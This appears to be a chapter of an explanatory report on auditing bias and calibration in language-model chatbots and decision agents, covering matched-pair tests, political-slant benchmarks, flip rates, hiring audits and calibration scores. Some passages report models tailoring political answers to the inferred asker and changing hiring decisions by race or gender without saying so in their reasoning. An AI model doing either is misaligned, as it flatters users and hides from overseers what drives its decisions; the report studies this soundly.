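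The formula doesn't determine what belongs in s and what belongs in d. A shop might think a customer's limited English should make no difference to the answer, or that it justifies a shorter and simpler one. Truong and colleagues say they make such disagreements explicit but don't resolve them. This lets two evaluators who get different results check whether they disagree about the chatbot or about fairness.

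### Word associations, classifiers and word lists

Evaluators commonly measure group differences in generated text in three ways. One is to count which words appear near words for each group. Chu and colleagues give the formula for a co-occurrence score:

bias(w) = log [P(w | female) / P(w | male)]

Here P(w | g) is w's share of the words near group g's terms, divided by those terms' share of all words in the text. A positive score means w is associated more with women. If male and female terms are equally common, and "leader" makes up 0.2% of the words near female terms and 0.4% of those near male terms, its score is log 0.5, or about −0.69. The division can make the score misleading when one group's terms are more common. If "leader" makes up 0.3% of the words near both groups' terms, but the text has twice as many male terms, the score is about +0.69. An evaluator can avoid this by generating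 equal amounts of text about each group.

Word association measures ignore what a sentence means, so "she was never considered as a leader" counts as linking women with leadership. They also can't show how a chatbot treats its users, because a reply addressed to "you" may contain no gendered words.

Another method uses a separate classifier to score texts for qualities such as sentiment or toxicity. The evaluator writes prompts that differ only in the group they mention and compares the average scores. This method takes more context into account, but it adds the classifier's own errors. Truong and colleagues cite research in which toxicity measures did not account for differences in dialect and flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. A chatbot that copied its users' dialect might therefore seem more hostile to some groups than it was.

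The simplest method is to count words from a fixed list, such as slurs or hedges like "might" and "perhaps". Anyone can inspect the list and repeat the count, but the method misses whatever isn't on the list. Chu and colleagues describe recommendation letters in which ChatGPT portrayed Kelly as warm and amiable and Joseph as a natural leader. Counting insults would not detect this difference. It would also include slurs that a text quotes in order to condemn them.

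None of these methods would detect the problem if the returns chatbot left out the rule on faulty goods only when writing to group B, because every reply could still be polite and free of stereotypes. As with factual checks, detecting the omission requires a list of what the answer should contain.

### Matched pairs

In a matched-pair design, evaluators send a system two inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership and compare the outputs. The design follows field experiments in which economists sent employers similar CVs under different names. If the rest of the input is identical, any difference beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the signal.

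The signal may convey more than group membership, though. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* separates names, writing style and stated identity, and notes that a name can suggest class as well as ethnicity. Dialect is harder to test because changing it changes the wording of the request. A job title can also justify a different answer, since a senior manager may need different career advice from a trainee. Models infer users' demographics poorly from realistic conversations, according to research cited in the same paper, so a test that states a name at the start may exaggerate the group differences that occur in ordinary use.

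*Beyond Third-Person Audits* tested the design with Chilean names. It used 118 user profiles built from first names and surnames that Chileans associate with a gender and with high or low social status. Each request began with the user's name and then asked in Spanish for practical advice in one of nine areas. The study sent the requests to GPT-4o mini, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-3.6-27B, and measured the vocabulary, sentence structure, hedging, sentiment and advice content of the answers. Two language models also rated how technical and helpful the answers were.

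Across all nine areas, the differences were small and mostly not statistically significant. The clearest differences were in GPT-4o mini's employment advice, where replies to high-status names were 0.48 standard deviations more positive. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random reply to a high-status name would be more positive than a random reply to a low-status name about 63% of the time. Replies to low-status names contained more hedges, but also more emphatic words such as "clearly". Replies to high-status names used more words about networks and action, and the judge rated them as slightly more helpful (0.26 standard deviations).

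Qwen-2.5 also treated the two groups differently on employment, but was more positive towards low-status names. Qwen-3.6, the newest of the three, showed no significant differences in stance. The researchers looked at many combinations of model, area and measure without correcting for all of them together, and highlighted employment because its effects were largest. The judge's helpfulness ratings also correlated at only 0.42 with human ratings. The reversal between models seems the most useful result, because it means that auditing one model is little help in predicting which group another would favor.

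Other studies have found differences in more concrete outcomes. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* cites Kearney and colleagues, who found that textual markers of a user's social background can change the facts a model states. It also cites Sorokovikova and colleagues, who found bias when models suggested a salary to ask for, but none when models answered MMLU questions with the same kinds of persona. A salary is easier to interpret than a sentiment score because anyone can see how much money a lower figure would cost the user.

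### Reasons given for the same decision

A system can also make the same decision for two people and justify it differently. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested this with 80 scenarios in hiring, medical triage, credit and law. Each scenario stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it. Veldanda changed the person's name or description and compared the two explanations, which gave 400 pairs across five models.

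Veldanda scored the explanations on eight measures, including length, number of distinct reasons, sentiment, hedging and reading level. All eight differed significantly between the paired explanations, with p-values below 10⁻⁶². The average gap in length was about 30 words.

These results can't establish that the models treated groups differently. Veldanda used the absolute size of each gap and tested whether it was above zero. An absolute gap is never negative, so almost any two texts that aren't identical will count as evidence of disparity. The test would probably have found a gap between two explanations for the same person too. The reported effect sizes, which divide the average gap by its standard deviation, range from 0.46 to 0.86. If the differences were only noise, normally distributed around zero, the effect size would be about 1.3.

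Signed differences are more informative because random gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Veldanda reports 25 signed differences, covering five measures and five kinds of comparison. Four were significant at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men and contained more reasons. Explanations for Muslims contained 1.55 fewer reasons than those for Christians and had a higher reading level. None of the differences by race or age was significant. The religious comparison used only eight scenarios, so it needs repeating.

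Qwen3 32B had the largest gaps, and sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for another. Veldanda limited outputs to 512 tokens and removed the model's reasoning before scoring, so some explanations may have been short because they reached the token limit. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain decisions equally well to everyone, did not significantly reduce the gaps in style. Veldanda suggests that the disparities come from training and are too deeply embedded for a prompt to fix. But a fairness instruction would also fail to reduce the gaps if they were random variation.

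The missing control is a pair in which nothing relevant changes, such as two runs of the same prompt or two names from the same group. *Testing whether an agent's decisions depend on group membership* uses this kind of control for decisions.

### Political slant

Political slant is a systematic error that can exist without any difference in how a system treats demographic groups. A chatbot could give every user the same answers and still favor one party in all of them. Measuring slant, like measuring any systematic error, requires a target, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

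OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions covering 100 topics, each from five political angles ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". The GPT-5 thinking model grades the answers from 0 to 1 for dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side unequally, and refusing without good reason. The highest scores among the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity the most.

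The score measures how much bias an answer contains, but not its direction. A model biased toward liberals in some answers and equally toward conservatives in others would score badly even though its slant averaged zero. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but that percentage covers all responses, including nonpolitical ones such as recipes and spreadsheets. If one response in 1,000 were political, the estimate would be consistent with bias in almost 10% of political responses.

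A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applied the matched-pair design to politics. Each of 1,350 prompt pairs contains requests for the same kind of help from two opposing positions, such as essays for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model helped both sides with equal depth, engagement and evidence. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

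Small gaps in this ranking mean little. The Claude models had a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. The scores also don't show which side received the weaker answers. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5's verdict on 92% of pairs, but the two disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

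Anthropic separately measures how often a model mentions opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8 mentions them much more often than Opus 4.7. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is more even-handed, because the model could be adding objections only to one side's essays.

In 2026, researchers at the design studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A forced choice also exaggerates weak preferences, since a model that leans slightly one way in every race can choose the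 same party every time.

Researchers in Sweden gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and compared the positions in the roughly 148,000 resulting texts with those of the parliamentary parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) ask models how they would vote on real motions and compare the answers with how each party voted.

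Questionnaires are easier to run but give less stable results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave the Political Compass Test, a quiz that places people on economic and social scales, to eight open-weight models in 300 versions and 14 languages. Most models scored as left-wing and libertarian on average, but their positions depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format.

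The asker's apparent politics affects the answers even more. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put survey questions to six models and compared the answers with those of American voters. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. This fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

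Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that part of the usual left lean comes from models giving the answers they infer the auditor wants. When asked which answer the asker wanted, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time even when the asker had given no identity. A model told "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" may also have taken this as a request to answer as a conservative Republican. In either case, a single questionnaire score is a poor guide to what users with different politics will see.

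### What would count as neutral

These results needn't contradict each other, because the tests use different standards of neutrality. A model could write equally good essays for two candidates and still choose the same party whenever it was forced to pick. Anthropic's test requires equal help for both sides. The Swedish study uses the middle of a country's party system, which would move if the parties did. Other studies rely on readers' judgments, such as a Stanford study described by Harrison (2025), in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models.

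The choice of definition has political consequences. Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, criticized OpenAI for leaving a key term undefined. Anthropic says there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no definition could be fully neutral, because moderate views are also a political position, declining to answer favors whichever side is already stronger, and presenting both sides equally can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a related argument by the philosopher John Rawls that neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects cannot all be achieved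 together.

Fisher and colleagues still think neutrality is worth approximating, and they describe eight ways to do it. Two of them conflict. Uniform neutrality means giving everyone roughly the same answer whatever their background, while reflective neutrality means matching each user's outlook. The models Törnberg and Schimmel tested clearly fail the uniform version, but their shift towards conservative users is a step towards the reflective one. Another approximation, neutrality through diversity, relies on different models leaning in different directions. Grok and GPT came close to this in the midterm test, though it only helps voters who consult both.

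Equal treatment of matched requests is probably the easiest standard to defend, because it doesn't require locating the political center. The evaluator still has to choose which positions to treat as opposites. If one side's case rests on a factual error, an accurate model should give it weaker support, and the test would count that as bias.

### The outcome test

A matched-pair test requires an evaluator who can send altered inputs to the system. An outsider who has only a record of past decisions can instead use a benchmark test, which compares decision rates between groups, such as a bank's loan approval rates, usually after adjusting for income and other relevant differences. The comparison can mislead if the record leaves out something the bank knew.

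The outcome test compares what happened after favorable decisions for each group. If a bank's borrowers from group B repay more often than those from group A, the bank may have lent to group B applicants only when they were exceptionally safe. The test seems not to need a full record of each applicant, but it has a well-known flaw.

Comparing average repayment rates can suggest that a lender discriminated even when it held both groups to the same threshold, because the averages include all borrowers, while discrimination concerns the applicants who only just qualified. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, illustrate it with a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In their example, 71% of borrowers in one group repay and 64% in the other. This gap could arise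 if half of the first group's borrowers have a 55% chance of repaying and half have an 87% chance, while the second group's borrowers are split evenly between 55% and 73%.

Gaebler and Goel solve this problem by combining the tests. They infer discrimination against a group only if it has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. In the example above, the group that repaid more often also received loans more often, so the combined test correctly shows no evidence of discrimination.

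The combined test provably works under one main condition: as the chance of repayment rises, the share of applicants who belong to group B must either rise throughout or fall throughout. If group B is generally the safer group, its approval rate can't be lower unless it faces a higher threshold. If it is generally the riskier group, its repayment rate can't be higher unless it faces a higher threshold. A lower approval rate together with a higher repayment rate therefore points to a double standard in either case.

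The condition can fail when one group's chances are much more spread out than the other's. Gaebler and Goel construct a case with a single 50% threshold in which one group has a lower approval rate (38% against 50%) and a higher repayment rate (67% against 62%). The combined test would wrongly report discrimination. But in data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions, the condition held approximately, and the test was nearly always right in simulations based on those data.

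The outcome test applies to the refund classifier but not to a chatbot's free text, which has no equivalent of repayment. The shop paid a smaller share of claims from group B than from group A, and a larger share of group B's paid claims were valid, so both tests suggest that group B faced a higher standard. With only 40 paid claims in group B and 62 in group A, the gap in validity could be due to chance. If the gap is real, the problem must be in the scores, because the shop used the same cut-off of 0.5 for everyone. A group B claim with a score of 0.5 would be more likely to be valid than a group A claim with the same score.

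## Testing whether an agent's decisions depend on group membership

An evaluator can apply the matched-pair design directly to the decisions of an agent that pays claims or screens applicants. For example, a shop can send its refund agent every claim twice, changing only the name, which comes from group A in one version and group B in the other. The flip rate is the share of claims on which the two decisions differ.

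Some of those flips have nothing to do with the names, because an agent can change its decision when it sees exactly the same claim again. The instability floor is how often this happens. To measure it, the evaluator runs each claim several times under one name and calculates the share of pairs of runs that disagree. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how the flip rate and the floor are related for yes/no decisions, and measures the floor for a clinical agent.

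### How a flip rate can hide a difference

Take a single claim. Let p be the chance that the agent pays it under the group A name, and q the chance that it pays under the group B name. Two runs under the group A name disagree if one pays and the other refuses, which can happen in either order, so the floor is 2p(1 − p). For group B it is 2q(1 − q). One run under each name gives different decisions with probability:

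p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

The average of the two floors is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this from the line above leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which is (q − p)². So:

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (q − p)²

If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the floors are 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49. The squared difference between p and q adds 0.01, so the expected flip rate is 0.50, the same as group A's floor. An evaluator who measured only that floor would see no effect of the name, although a group B customer is ten percentage points more likely to get the money. The expected flip rate can also fall below group A's floor. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.7, that floor is 0.48 and the expected flip rate is 0.46.

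Measuring both floors solves this problem in principle, but an excess of 0.01 is hard to distinguish from chance. The flip rate works better when the effect is large and the agent is otherwise consistent. If an agent always refuses a claim under one name and always pays it under the other, both floors are zero and the flip rate is 1. For smaller effects, a flip rate close to the floor is not evidence that the agent is fair.

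### Counting which way the decisions flip

The flip rate is weak partly because it does not show which group each flip favors. In the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the agent pays only under the group B name with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and only under the group A name with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Over 1,000 such claims, the evaluator should expect about 500 flips, 300 favoring group B and 200 favoring group A.

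McNemar's test uses this imbalance. It ignores claims that received the same decision under both names and counts how many flips went each way. If the name makes no difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 300 to 200 would occur about once in 100,000 tries. The test needs only one run under each name and no estimate of the floor, but it needs enough flips. With 100 claims, the expected split would be 30 to 20, and chance alone would produce one at least that uneven about 20% of the time. With only four flips, the p-value is 0.125 even if all four go the same way.

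The test can also miss effects that cancel out. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated an agent whose decisions shifted by about ten percentage points between two patient descriptions. When every shift favored the same group, the test detected the effect in 94% of simulations with 300 cases, but in only 0.4% with 16 cases. When half the shifts favored each group, it detected an effect in about 5% of simulations with 300 cases, no better than the false alarm rate the test allows. A screening agent that prefers men for warehouse jobs and women for care jobs could pass for the same reason. An evaluator who suspects this can test each type of job separately, or run every case many times under both names to estimate p and q directly.

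### How often a clinical agent disagrees with itself

To measure the floor, Bellibatlu and colleagues built FairMedAgent, software that calls a model five times per patient visit to judge urgency, order tests, decide on admission after seeing fixed results, prescribe, and write up the visit. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times with the patient description unchanged, then compared every pair of runs of the same case on six yes/no decisions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, their main model, 374 of 4,320 comparisons disagreed, a floor of 8.7%.

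They repeated the measurement on five other models, with six runs per case for one and ten for the rest. The floors across all six models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The table shows the main model and the models with the lowest and highest floors.

| Decision | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3 4B | Phi-3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2% | 0% | 6.2% |
| Prescribe any opioid | 2.5% | 1.3% | 11.1% |
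| Refer to another service | 7.5% | 0% | 44.4% |
| Rate as highly urgent | 7.6% | 0% | 31.0% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% | 3.5% | 31.2% |
| Urge caution over controlled drugs | 17.9% | 10.4% | 18.1% |
| **All six decisions** | 8.7% | 2.5% | 23.7% |

Phi-3 mini's referrals were close to random, since tossing a coin for every decision would give a floor of 50%. Qwen3 4B is about the same size but was the steadiest of the six models, so size did not predict the floor here. The floor also has to be measured for each decision, because a flip rate of 10% would be well above Haiku's floor for intensive care but well below its floor for controlled drugs.

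The prompt gave the models no criteria for when to urge caution, which may explain part of the high floor for controlled drugs. Haiku made the same choice in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so its whole floor came from the other 21. An agent that refused pain relief to every patient would have a floor of zero, so a low floor isn't a sign of good care.

Developers can lower the floor by running an agent several times and taking the majority decision. With five runs per vote, Haiku's floor fell from 8.7% to 5.3%, a 39% reduction (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%). Setting the temperature to zero had a larger effect on the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. The floor fell to 2.7% for Phi-3 mini and to zero for the other three. The model gpt-oss-20b, hosted by an outside provider, still had a floor of 2.3% at temperature zero.

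Settings such as temperature can change an agent's decisions, so an evaluator should test the agent with the settings it will have in service. Suppose an agent's chance of paying a claim is 0.45 under one name and 0.55 under the other. If the agent always takes the likelier option at temperature zero, it would refuse every time under the first name and pay every time under the second. If the chances were 0.6 and 0.9, it would pay every time under both names, and the test would miss a difference three times as large.

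FairMedAgent has not yet produced an estimate of bias. In a pilot with four cases, the researchers changed the patient's description and compared 24 decisions with those for a reference patient. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people on low incomes, changed six decisions. Repeating the reference description word for word changed five. Without that control, the six changes could have been mistaken for an effect of race, sex or insurance. The researchers also found that the reference prompt had different wording at the prescribing step, which invalidated some comparisons.

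### Comparing six groups at once

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) covers decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. The researchers wrote 48 profiles with no demographic details and presented each one under six names, with one male and one female name typical of each of three groups: White, Black and Hispanic Americans. They collected 7,909 decisions from four models (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B). Each decision included a score, such as a candidate rating from 0 to 100.

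A natural measure of disparity is the spread, the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores for the same profile. The spread of six scores tends to be larger than the difference between two, even when group membership has no effect. This explains almost all of the ratio of about 2.4 that the researchers took as evidence of substantial disparity in an earlier draft, where they divided the average spread by the average difference between two identical runs.

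The gap between the highest and lowest group scores tends to grow with the number of groups, even when the names have no effect. Two fair dice differ by about 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by about 4.1, because more rolls give more chances of an extreme result. If group scores are independent draws from the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 1.128σ for two groups and 2.534σ for six. When the names have no effect, a six-group comparison will therefore show a disparity about 2.25 times as large, on average, as a two-group comparison.

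The same inflation affects yes/no decisions if an evaluator counts how often the decisions for six groups are not all the same. If the agent outputs yes with probability p whatever the name, this happens with probability 1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶, compared with 2p(1 − p) for two groups. At p = 0.1, these probabilities are 47% and 18%, a ratio of 2.6.

The simplest correction is to divide the ratio by 2.25, which turns 2.4 into about 1.07. Morla and colleagues preferred a method that doesn't assume a bell curve. They measured how far repeated scores for the same profile and name differed from their average, drew six of these deviations at random, scaled them to the noise in that profile, and recorded the spread. They then divided the observed spread by the average over many draws, which is the spread that noise alone should produce among six groups.

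The correction removed most of the apparent disparity, reducing the number of combinations of model, domain and prompt with a ratio above 1 from 32 to 10 out of 40. Several of those ten came from a model that gave almost identical outputs on repeated runs, so the noise in the denominator was close to zero and the ratio meant little.

However, the corrected floor may be slightly too high. In the main analysis, 11 combinations had confidence intervals entirely below 1, meaning that the six groups differed less than expected from noise alone. A real group effect can only widen the expected spread, so these results suggest that the method sometimes overstates the noise and could miss a small disparity.

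### A small effect in hiring

A spread also can't show whether the same group keeps coming last. Morla and colleagues tested this by shuffling the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checking how often the shuffled group averages differed as much as the real ones. This test can detect a shift much smaller than the noise in a single score if the shift recurs across profiles.

After correction for the number of tests, four of 34 combinations showed a consistent difference. All four were in hiring, two with Sonnet, one with Fable and one with Llama. In each, candidates with White men's names had the lowest average score, 1.44 to 2.67 points below the highest group on the 100-point scale. When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50% of candidates with White men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, a gap that fails the four-fifths rule used in US employment law.

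The direction is less certain than these four results suggest. In two other combinations that narrowly missed significance, Haiku rated White men's names lowest under one prompt and Black men's names lowest under another. The researchers also changed which tests to count after seeing the data, and other reasonable rules would have produced three or six significant results. But White men's names came last in both the original 12 hiring profiles and the 12 the researchers added later, which makes it less likely that the pattern is due to chance alone.

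Neither lending nor triage showed a significant effect. The lending result is informative because Llama approved 56% of the borderline applications, so a name could have shifted the approval rate in either direction. With only 12 profiles, however, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The triage result is even weaker evidence, because a clinician who reviewed the profiles objected that the benchmark's yes/no question implies accepting or rejecting patients, whereas triage ranks them by priority.

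AgentFairBench makes each decision with a single model call, so it doesn't test agents that work over several steps. Its conditions differ only in the instructions. In the "panel" condition, the model imagines a debate between two reviewers in one reply. In another, it can ask for more information but never receives any. Disparity did not grow steadily as the instructions became more elaborate, but this is weak evidence about agents that use tools or pass work to each other. Morla and colleagues cite a simulation of credit scoring by several agents in which bias emerged that no single agent could account for. FairMedAgent runs a real sequence of calls but has so far measured only noise.

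### Larger audits of single decisions

Audits of single hiring decisions have used far more data. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented resumes for 20 entry-level jobs. They assigned names at random and drew each applicant's experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions, rather than using matched pairs. This design gives the groups equal qualifications on average. Noise between runs averages out over many resumes, so it doesn't bias the comparison.

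Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher out of 100, White women 0.223 higher, and Black men 0.303 lower. Averaging over gender would have hidden most of the racial difference. Black applicants overall scored only 0.074 points below White applicants, because the advantage for Black women offset the penalty for Black men.

Gaps this small can still affect who gets hired. If an employer accepted everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of applicants would qualify. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to qualify than similar White men, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five, so a small average gap probably means that a few resumes' scores changed by five points or more, and that some of them crossed the threshold. The researchers later tested four more models, including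 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models favored women, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

Newer results vary by model and by audit. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) covers 14 models, with more than 24,000 paired job postings for each. An OpenAI model from 2023 favored White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favored Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no significant gap. Every model from 2024 or later either favored Black applicants or showed no significant racial gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.92 points, whereas An and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 favored women. The two audits used different materials, and the provider may have changed the model between them, so a result for one model name may not hold for another hiring task.

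The direction of the disparity can also change with the task. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, for example in negotiations over a car. The advice was least favorable for people with names associated with Black women, whereas An and colleagues found that Black women's resumes scored highest.

### When realistic details bring bias back

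A deployed agent sees much more than a resume and a short instruction. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this added context affects discrimination in hiring decisions. The researchers gave models real resumes from information technology workers, changed the names, and tried four different instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, these instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates below 2% for the four open-weight models. The researchers then added a company's name, location, and culture description from public careers pages. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11% in favor of Black candidates.

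GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed gaps of 6–9% when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. The gaps always favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

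A team that tests its agent with a short prompt could therefore pass a system that fails in use. It is safer to run the audit with the full prompt, including company details and any limit on how many people the agent may accept. Karvonen and Marks's tests were still simpler than real hiring, since they usually left out a detailed job description. An and colleagues added real job postings in one check, and their results held.

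Evaluators need to compare a model's decisions across groups, because its reasoning may not reveal that group membership affected them. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model never mentioned either in its reasoning. Some of those decisions might also have changed between identical runs, but noise is unlikely to explain the overall 10–11% gap in interview rates.

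### What else a name signals

A name can suggest more than race and gender. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in AgentFairBench without seeing any profiles. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also judged Black names to be lower in social status in 56% of ratings, and White names in none. They assumed people with Hispanic names were foreign-born in 95% of ratings. A gap in an agent's decisions between Black and White names could therefore reflect assumptions about class, and a gap between Hispanic and White names could reflect assumptions about immigration.

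Pronunciation could also help explain why White men's names scored lowest, because the volunteers found them slightly harder to say than the average of the other groups. When the researchers removed every name with the surname Schroeder, including the hardest one to say, White men's names still scored lowest in three of the four significant results. This makes pronunciation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

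Models can also prefer particular names for no obvious reason. In *Fragile preferences*, a study of how option order affects models, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64% of 128 comparisons, although the researchers had picked names to avoid racial and ethnic cues. AgentFairBench has only five names per group, so a few such preferences could look like a group effect. Using many names per group would help, as would measuring how often a decision changes when one name is replaced with another from the same group.

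Stating the patient's race outright, as FairMedAgent does, avoids the problem of what a name implies. But real records often reveal race indirectly, and a name or an address might affect a model's decision even when an explicit label does not. An explicit label also adds a detail to the prompt, and any added detail might change a decision, so Bellibatlu and colleagues included control descriptions that mentioned eye color or an invented nationality.

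Removing names doesn't remove every signal of race either. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous resumes and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The open-weight models favored candidates linked to the Black colleges. College names also suggest prestige and region, so the researchers tested whether race explained the preference. Using separate invented scenarios, they found the direction in each model's internal activations that distinguished Black from White people, and moved every activation to the midpoint along it. This removed most of the college effect, which suggests that the models were responding to race. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the scenarios partly relied on names to signal race, and the direction may therefore also have captured social status.

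## Calibration within groups

Even when an agent makes equally good decisions for two groups, its confidence scores can be less reliable for one of them. Suppose a shop lets its chatbot reply without review whenever its confidence is at least 80%, and passes other questions to staff. If those unchecked replies are right 95% of the time in English and 80% of the time in Spanish, the ones Spanish-speaking customers get are four times as likely to be wrong.

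### Scoring a confidence number

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and states only two levels of confidence.

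| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 10 points |
| 50% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 10 points |

Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10.

The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, a wrong answer has a squared error of 0.64 and a correct one has 0.04. The chatbot's Brier score is 0.16.

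A system can have a perfect ECE and still be useless for deciding which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The chatbot in the table is also right 70% of the time, so it could reduce its ECE from 0.10 to zero by stating 70% for every answer. The shop could then no longer use confidence to pick out the 40 answers that most need checking. The Brier score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.21, correctly reflecting this loss of useful information.

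Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, use a standard result that explains this:

Brier score = average squared calibration gap + average of a(1 − a)

Here a is the accuracy of the answers given at each confidence level. The second term is small when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The two terms are 0.01 and 0.15 for the original chatbot, and 0 and 0.21 with constant confidence. A lower Brier score therefore doesn't necessarily mean better calibration. A third measure, AUROC, measures only the separation, as the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.79 for the original chatbot and 0.5 with constant confidence, the same as chance.

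ECE also depends on the bins. If the evaluator put all 100 answers into one bin, the average confidence would be 68% and the accuracy 70%, so the ECE would fall from 0.10 to 0.02. In practice, the differences are usually smaller. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed the ECE of one model's confidences under five binning rules and got values from 0.133 to 0.156. Two methods of correcting the confidences ranked in the same order under every rule, so the ranking of methods may stay the same even when the binning rule changes their ECE.

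Expected calibration error (ECE) is more sensitive to the number of bins when models state their own confidence, because they tend to use a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU questions clustered at values such as 90, 95 and 100, and that its ECE differed by up to about 13% (relative) between 10 and 20 bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a partial remedy called ECESweep, which increases the number of bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

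### Where a confidence number for text comes from

The refund classifier gave a score with each decision, but when the output is free text, an evaluator has to obtain a score separately. The probabilities that a language model assigns to its words are a poor substitute, because they depend partly on how the answer is phrased. The main alternatives are to ask the model how confident it is, to measure how well several of its answers agree, or to use a separate predictor.

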